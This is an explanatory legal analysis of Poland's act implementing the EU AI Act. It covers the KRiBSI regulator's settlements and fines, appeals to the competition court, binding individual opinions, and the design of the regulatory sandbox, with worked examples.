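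A party that accepts must accept the whole text without reservations and gives up its right to appeal. If it later breaks its promises in a significant way, KRiBSI can reopen the case for up to ten years.

The Polish Act rules out a settlement if the breach led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. These exclusions come from the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which also covers breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The Polish Act leaves that item out, so a company that discriminated against thousands of people could still settle.

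The government's memorandum gives no reason for the omission. A likely explanation is that so many breaches of the AI Act affect fundamental rights that excluding them would have left few cases to settle. That would justify allowing some settlements in such cases, but not treating all of them more leniently than cases of property damage.

During the parliamentary debate, PiS complained that settlements lacked safeguards against corruption. There are some safeguards, since KRiBSI must consider how the settling party ended the breach, how much it disclosed and what it promised to repair. KRiBSI must also publish its decisions, with business secrets removed.

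However, the criticism has some merit. KRiBSI calculates the discount from a fine it never imposed, so a low starting figure could hide a second discount. The company has waived its appeal and the complainant is not a party, so neither can ask the competition court to review the result.

### A worked example

Suppose a company with a turnover of €200 million uses AI to assess the emotions of its call-centre staff, which Article 5 of the AI Act bans except for medical or safety reasons. Seven per cent of its turnover is €14 million. The fixed amount is higher, so the ceiling is €35 million, provided the company is too large for the small-firm rule. (The percentage only becomes decisive above a turnover of €500 million.)

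KRiBSI concludes that €4 million would be an appropriate fine. What the company pays depends on how it behaves.

| What the company does | Reduction | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Neither settles nor carries out a warning | None | €4 million |
| Settles after KRiBSI opens the case | 20–70% | €1.2–3.2 million |
| Stops, reports itself and settles | 30–90% | €0.4–2.8 million |
| Carries out an earlier warning within three months of receiving the fine | 10–50% | €2–3.6 million |

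The last reduction is separate from settlement. It is available only if KRiBSI issued a warning and the breach did not cause death or serious harm to health.

The ranges overlap so much that a company that reports itself could pay €2.8 million, while one that ignores a warning until it is fined could pay €2 million. KRiBSI can avoid such results by keeping the largest discounts for companies that come forward early. Until it has published a few decisions, though, lawyers cannot promise clients that confessing is the cheapest option.

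### Public bodies and petty offences

The AI Act lets each country decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined. Poland's Act does not exempt them or set a lower maximum for them. According to the memorandum to the Sejm, the government wanted fines to cover both the public and the private sector. The government compared this with data protection law, but Poland's data protection statute limits fines on most public bodies to 100,000 zł. A city that uses a prohibited AI system could in principle be fined up to €35 million.

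Fines go to the state budget, so a fine on a ministry would mostly move money within the state, and publication of the decision would probably hurt the ministry more. A fined city would lose the money, and its residents would bear the cost.

The Act also makes it a petty offence to obstruct an inspection or proceedings, or to disobey an urgent order to stop using or withdraw a dangerous system. Courts can punish either offence with a fine or with restriction of liberty, which usually means unpaid community work. People who act on behalf of a company are liable too. Giving false information is instead subject to fines under the AI Act, so that nobody is penalised twice for it.

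Under Poland's general rules, a fine for a petty offence is normally no more than 5,000 zł. That is very little for defying an order about a system that endangers people's lives, so KRiBSI will have to rely on its much larger administrative fines to deter companies.

### Appeals

A party has a month to appeal to the competition court against a decision. It files the appeal through KRiBSI, which has 14 days to change its decision if it agrees with the objections. The deadline for challenging a warning is a week. The court fee is 1,000 zł for an appeal against a decision and 500 zł for a challenge to an order.

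The government chose this court because it already hears appeals against the competition authority's decisions, and because a single court can build expertise and consistent case law. The court can cancel or change a decision and rule on the substance of the case. Parties can then appeal to a higher court and bring a final appeal on points of law, whatever the sum at stake.

A fine is due 30 days after the decision becomes final. An appeal suspends payment, possibly for years. A company that is short of money can also ask to pay later or in instalments, with interest. The Act has no rule that an appeal suspends an order to correct a breach, and KRiBSI can make a decision enforceable at once if people are likely to be harmed.

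### Attempts to soften the procedure

At the bill's second reading, Konfederacja tried to make enforcement easier on companies. The Sejm committee recommended rejecting all 13 of the party's amendments. The table shows those that would have changed the procedure most.

| Konfederacja's proposal | The Act |
|---|---|
| Inspectors get data in computer systems only if it is absolutely necessary to assess an AI system's risks | Inspectors get data related to the inspection |
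| Companies need not prove that a document has legal protection | Companies must prove it |
| KRiBSI cannot order a company that ignores a warning to inform its users | KRiBSI can |
| Up to 90% off a fine for carrying out a warning late | Up to 50% off |
| One month to challenge an order | One week |

The committee gave no reasons in its report, but the government had already defended the rule on legal protection in its memorandum, arguing that companies could otherwise label documents confidential just to obstruct an inspection. The argument is convincing because only the company knows why it wrote a document, and a court settles any dispute.

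The proposed test of absolute necessity would have invited disputes over almost every request. A 90 per cent discount for late compliance would have given companies a reason to wait for the fine before complying. Konfederacja's best point was about the one-week deadline for challenging orders. A warning can include an order to block a company's main product, and a week is not long to find a lawyer and prepare a case.

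The committee supported all six amendments from the Left, most of which were technical. One gave companies 21 days to report on a warning, compared with the 14 days described in the government's memorandum. Konfederacja had proposed the same deadline in slightly different words.

### First complaints and planned inspections

On 30 September, Rzeczpospolita reported in the headline of its interview with KRiBSI's chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, that the first complaints were already arriving. The complaints procedure had not started, and KRiBSI could not yet open proceedings over them. By 2 November, KRiBSI had launched its online services and had a complaints page on its website, but its news page listed no decisions.

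At her Senate hearing in September, Krzypkowska argued that a regulator must know what it is like to introduce an AI system to check one properly, Rzeczpospolita reported. She also named targets for the first inspections. Emotion recognition at work is a sensible one to start with, because employers have had plenty of time to comply with the ban and inspectors can ask them directly what software they use.

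Her other targets will be harder to pursue. They are tools that create child sexual abuse material and "undressing" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The bans on them are only days old, and an anonymous developer outside the EU can ignore warnings and fines.

KRiBSI is unlikely to fine anyone before the end of 2026. If it starts with an inspection and gives the company a chance to follow its recommendations, the notice period, the time for objections and the minimum deadline for corrections add up to 51 days before proceedings begin. The proceedings can then take another six months, so the first contested fines will probably come in 2027. An urgent order against a dangerous system could come much sooner.

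## Binding opinions and the regulatory sandbox

The Polish Act gives companies two ways to settle a legal question before KRiBSI opens a case against them. For 150 zł, a company can ask for an individual opinion, KRiBSI's written answer on how the law applies to a situation the company describes. The company can also compete for a place in the regulatory sandbox, where it would develop and test a system under KRiBSI's supervision. Opinions have been available since late October 2026. The sandbox had not opened by early November, and one of its two tracks includes exemptions that Poland probably has no power to grant.

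### How individual opinions work

Anyone who has to comply with the AI Act or the Polish Act can apply, as can anyone planning an activity that would bring them under either law, so a start-up can apply before it has written any code. A job applicant rejected by AI software presumably cannot apply, because the duties fall on the companies that make and use the software.

Under Articles 9 to 11 of the text in Dziennik Ustaw, the application must describe the facts in full, raise a single issue and give the applicant's own answer to it. Applicants must also declare that no court or authority is already dealing with the same facts. If the declaration is false, the opinion has no legal effect. An applicant must wait 30 days before applying again, so a company with four questions needs about 90 days to submit them all.

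KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in particularly complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the applicant's own answer counts as KRiBSI's opinion and the applicant gets its fee back. Polish tax law has a similar rule for advance rulings.

An opinion binds KRiBSI and any other state bodies it consulted, but only in that case and for the facts described. It does not bind the courts, the European Commission or authorities in other EU countries.

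KRiBSI can change or withdraw an opinion that turns out to be wrong, for instance after a court judgment or new guidelines from the European Commission. It cannot change an opinion that has had, or could have, irreversible effects. The Act does not expressly extend that protection to withdrawals, and the applicant cannot file a complaint against one. Having followed an opinion before it was changed or withdrawn must not harm the applicant.

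PIIT's *Stanowisko ustawa o systemach AI* (2024) criticized an early draft for leaving the legal form of these documents unclear and providing no way to challenge them. The final Act sets out their effects in detail, but its articles on opinions still provide no appeal. A company that disagrees with the opinion it receives may have to either comply or risk a fine, which it can then contest in the competition court.

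### Example: is a recruitment tool high-risk?

Suppose a Polish firm has built a tool that converts CVs into a common format and extracts each candidate's qualifications. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, for example by using personal data to predict their performance at work. The firm thinks its tool qualifies for the exemption.

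The firm applies for a binding opinion on 1 February 2027, ten months before the high-risk rules take effect. KRiBSI has until 3 March to answer, or until 2 April if it tells the firm that the case is particularly complicated. If KRiBSI agrees or does not reply in time, the firm can treat the tool as outside the high-risk rules. If KRiBSI disagrees, the firm still has at least eight months to prepare.

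The opinion covers only the tool as the firm described it. If the firm later adds a suitability score for each candidate, it will need a new opinion and will probably get a different answer. The guarantee against harm protects only the firm that applied for the opinion, not employers who buy the tool.

### Can silence override the AI Act?

Now suppose the tool scored candidates from the start, the firm argued that it was not high-risk, and KRiBSI missed the deadline. Under the Polish Act, KRiBSI would have confirmed the firm's position, even though that position contradicts the AI Act.

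This cannot change the tool's status, because an EU regulation takes precedence over a national statute. The EU's Court of Justice has also repeatedly held that a national authority's mistake cannot create a legitimate expectation of treatment contrary to a clear rule of EU law. KRiBSI would have to correct the opinion, and authorities in other countries could act against the tool in the meantime.

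It is less clear whether KRiBSI could fine the firm for the period before the correction. The Polish Act's guarantee against harm suggests it could not. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a fine just because a national authority's decision had misled it. However, the AI Act leaves member states more room to design their own penalties and makes fault a factor in setting fines. A firm that described its tool honestly should therefore be fairly safe from fines for the earlier period, but it could not keep relying on the opinion after the correction.

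Tacit opinions also reduce transparency. KRiBSI must publish its opinions, with names and business secrets removed, but when it misses a deadline, it has written nothing to publish. In such cases, it should publish the applicant's reasoning and state that it missed the deadline, so that people can find the opinions that were examined least.

### General explanations

KRiBSI can also issue general explanations of the law, on its own initiative or on request. They address important questions for everyone, so that the law is applied consistently. The Act sets no fee or deadline for them and does not limit who may request one, so a trade association or charity could ask on behalf of many people.

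Explanations can be more powerful in practice than individual opinions, although they lack the same binding force. If an individual opinion conflicts with an explanation issued under the same legal rules, KRiBSI can declare the opinion expired. A good explanation of when recruitment tools are high-risk would also save dozens of firms from each asking the same question.

### The sandbox's two tracks

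Providers, deployers and product manufacturers can enter the sandbox, while importers and distributors cannot. KRiBSI either exempts the participants it selects from certain requirements of the AI Act or helps them meet those requirements.

The exemptions can cover 14 areas, including training data, technical documentation, event logs, conformity assessment, CE marking and registration in the EU database. The list does not include human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50.

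Every item on the list belongs to the high-risk rules, which start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. A company that entered the sandbox in January 2027 and stayed for the maximum of 12 months would need an exemption only for the last few weeks. The first participants will therefore benefit far more from help with compliance than from the exemption.

### From the contest to the final report

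KRiBSI announces a contest and publishes the criteria. Each applicant submits a project plan that covers:

- the aims and the testing schedule
- the AI Act requirements that apply during testing
- the handling of personal data
- risk management
- the conditions for any tests in the real world

A contest team scores the applications and drafts a ranking. KRiBSI admits the highest-scoring projects until it reaches its limit on the number of people the projects may affect. Applicants without a seat or branch in the EU come last, whatever their score. Unsuccessful applicants have seven days to appeal to KRiBSI, which must appoint a different team and decide within another seven days.

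Micro, small and medium-sized firms take part in the sandbox free of charge. Local governments pay at most twice the monthly minimum wage, and everyone else pays at most four times. At the 2026 minimum wage of 4,806 zł, these limits are 9,612 zł and 19,224 zł. The minister sets the actual fees by regulation, and a draft regulation existed by September 2026, according to Biskupski's *Piaskownica regulacyjna. Szansa na rozwijanie technologii AI przez polskie firmy* (2026).

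A sandbox lasts between six and 12 months. Participants must tell users and other affected people that they are part of a test, and must publish the conditions on their websites. KRiBSI can inspect participants. If a participant breaks the conditions, KRiBSI gives it at least 30 days to fix the breach before excluding it, and the exclusion takes effect 14 days after notice. This is too slow for a dangerous test, so KRiBSI would have to use its urgent procedure instead.

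At the end of the project, KRiBSI evaluates it, writes a final report and confirms the company's participation. The company then has 90 days to ask for a free individual opinion on the system it tested. The table compares this opinion with the other documents KRiBSI issues.

| | Ordinary opinion | Opinion after the sandbox | General explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 150 zł | None | None set |
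| Deadline | 30 or 60 days | 14 days | None set |
| If KRiBSI misses the deadline | The applicant's answer stands | No consequence set | Not applicable |

Oddly, sandbox participants lose the benefit of the silence rule even though KRiBSI knows their systems better than anyone else's. The articles on opinions don't seem to prevent a participant from paying 150 zł for an ordinary opinion instead.

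### Can Poland grant exemptions?

Article 57 of the AI Act describes sandboxes as places to develop and test systems before they go on the market or into service. Authorities may not impose fines under the AI Act on providers that keep to their sandbox plan and conditions and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Providers remain liable for any damage they cause to other people.

Protection from fines is not an exemption from the AI Act's requirements. Article 57 does not expressly allow member states to waive those requirements, and a national statute cannot do so on its own. Many of the requirements on the Polish list do not apply before a system reaches the market, and Poland has no evident power to waive them afterwards.

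KRiBSI can avoid the conflict by treating an exemption as a promise not to insist on certain paperwork during testing. It should also warn deployers that Article 57 offers protection from fines to providers and prospective providers, so a city that tests software it has bought may not be covered.

Article 58 of the EU AI Act leaves the detailed rules on sandboxes to the European Commission and lists what those rules must ensure. The Polish Act's free entry for small firms fits that list, but its 12-month limit fits less well. Article 58 provides for authorities to extend a project, and the Polish Act does not.

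The ranking raises a similar problem because Article 62 of the AI Act gives priority to small and medium-sized firms with a seat or branch in the EU, while Poland favours EU-based applicants of any size. KRiBSI can correct this in the contest criteria. The Polish Act already makes duties in the European Commission's rules part of the sandbox, and those rules would override the Act in any conflict.

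### Personal data in the sandbox

UODO, the data protection authority, keeps its usual powers over participants but otherwise has an advisory role in the sandbox. The Act does not give it a seat on the contest team or a veto over projects.

This may fall short of the AI Act, which requires data protection authorities to be involved in supervising the parts of a sandbox that concern personal data. Article 57 protects participants from fines under data protection law only if the authority took an active part in supervision and gave them guidance, so a general opinion from UODO might not be enough. Companies that plan to use personal data should ask for specific advice before they start testing.

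### What business asked for

In 2024 KIG wanted KRiBSI to help create good rules for the industry and mediate between conflicting interests. It warned that companies would see a regulator with wide and often arbitrary powers as an obstacle. Binding opinions and the sandbox partly meet KIG's demand, though in both cases KRiBSI answers companies' questions rather than working with them as a partner.

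According to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, the state research funding agency NCBR feared that authorities in different countries would reach different decisions on the same product. It asked for a provision letting Poland coordinate its interpretation of the law with other member states. KRiBSI must now take account of recommendations from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, but a Polish opinion still has no force abroad.

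Many companies may not know what to ask for. In a survey of firms published on gov.pl, 86 per cent of respondents had heard of the AI Act, but most found the idea of a regulatory sandbox abstract. 74 per cent were interested in analysing how the law would affect them, but only 31 per cent had done so. A cheap opinion on a single question is probably more useful to such firms than a contest that requires a full project plan.

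### Money and technical facilities

In August 2026, Centrum Projektów Polska Cyfrowa (CPPC), a state agency that funds digital projects, opened a 35 million zł call to build an online portal and a secure testing environment. The amount is almost one and a half times the Polish Act's spending limit for 2027. Do Rzeczy's *Polska piaskownica AI. Ogłoszono nabór* (2026) described a regulatory track and a technological track, which do not match the two tracks in the Act.

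The portal's regulatory track offers companies and public bodies expert help with the AI Act, especially for high-risk systems. The technological track is only for central and local government. It will let them test AI without endangering their live systems, using Polish language models and computers at the Cyfronet and PCSS supercomputing centres. The portal's description does not mention exemptions.

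Brandsit's *Poland is building an AI 'sandbox' for 35 million zlotys* reported complaints that the project favours state and academic institutions over private data centres and suppliers. Critics also feared double funding, because public money would pay for the use of computers already bought with public money. The second complaint is weaker, because using existing machines can save money if the centres charge only for the extra costs.

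The Act also allows the minister to support innovation by funding research and development, issuing recommendations on good practice and providing the technology for KRiBSI's sandbox. By 31 March each year, the minister must report on how much computing power further AI development will need and how much energy it is likely to use.

### Has the sandbox opened, and is it the first in the EU?

In May 2026 Rzeczpospolita's *Wiceminister cyfryzacji* (2026) quoted deputy digital affairs minister Dariusz Standerski in its headline as saying that Poland would not wait for the EU on AI sandboxes. On 27 July Standerski promised a sandbox within three to four months, or by late November at the latest, according to Bankier.pl's *AI pod kontrolą państwa. Powstanie pierwsza taka piaskownica regulacyjna w UE* (2026).

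On 2 November, the front page of KRiBSI's website had a link for individual opinions but none for the sandbox, and its news section had no announcement of a contest or of any opinions. The lack of opinions is unsurprising, since applications had been possible for less than a week. The earliest applications could have led to a tacit opinion by the end of November. Poland still has time to meet the EU's August 2027 deadline for sandboxes, but the minister's timetable left KRiBSI less than four weeks from 2 November to run a contest.

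Spain created an AI sandbox by decree in November 2023 and selected twelve projects for it in 2025, although the headlines of Bankier.pl and Interia Biznes' *Koniec z inwigilacją przez AI. Powstanie pierwsza w UE piaskownica regulacyjna* (2026) called Poland's planned sandbox the first in the EU. Spain's programme began as a pilot before the AI Act was final, so Poland could at most claim to be first in some narrower sense, and only once its own sandbox opens.
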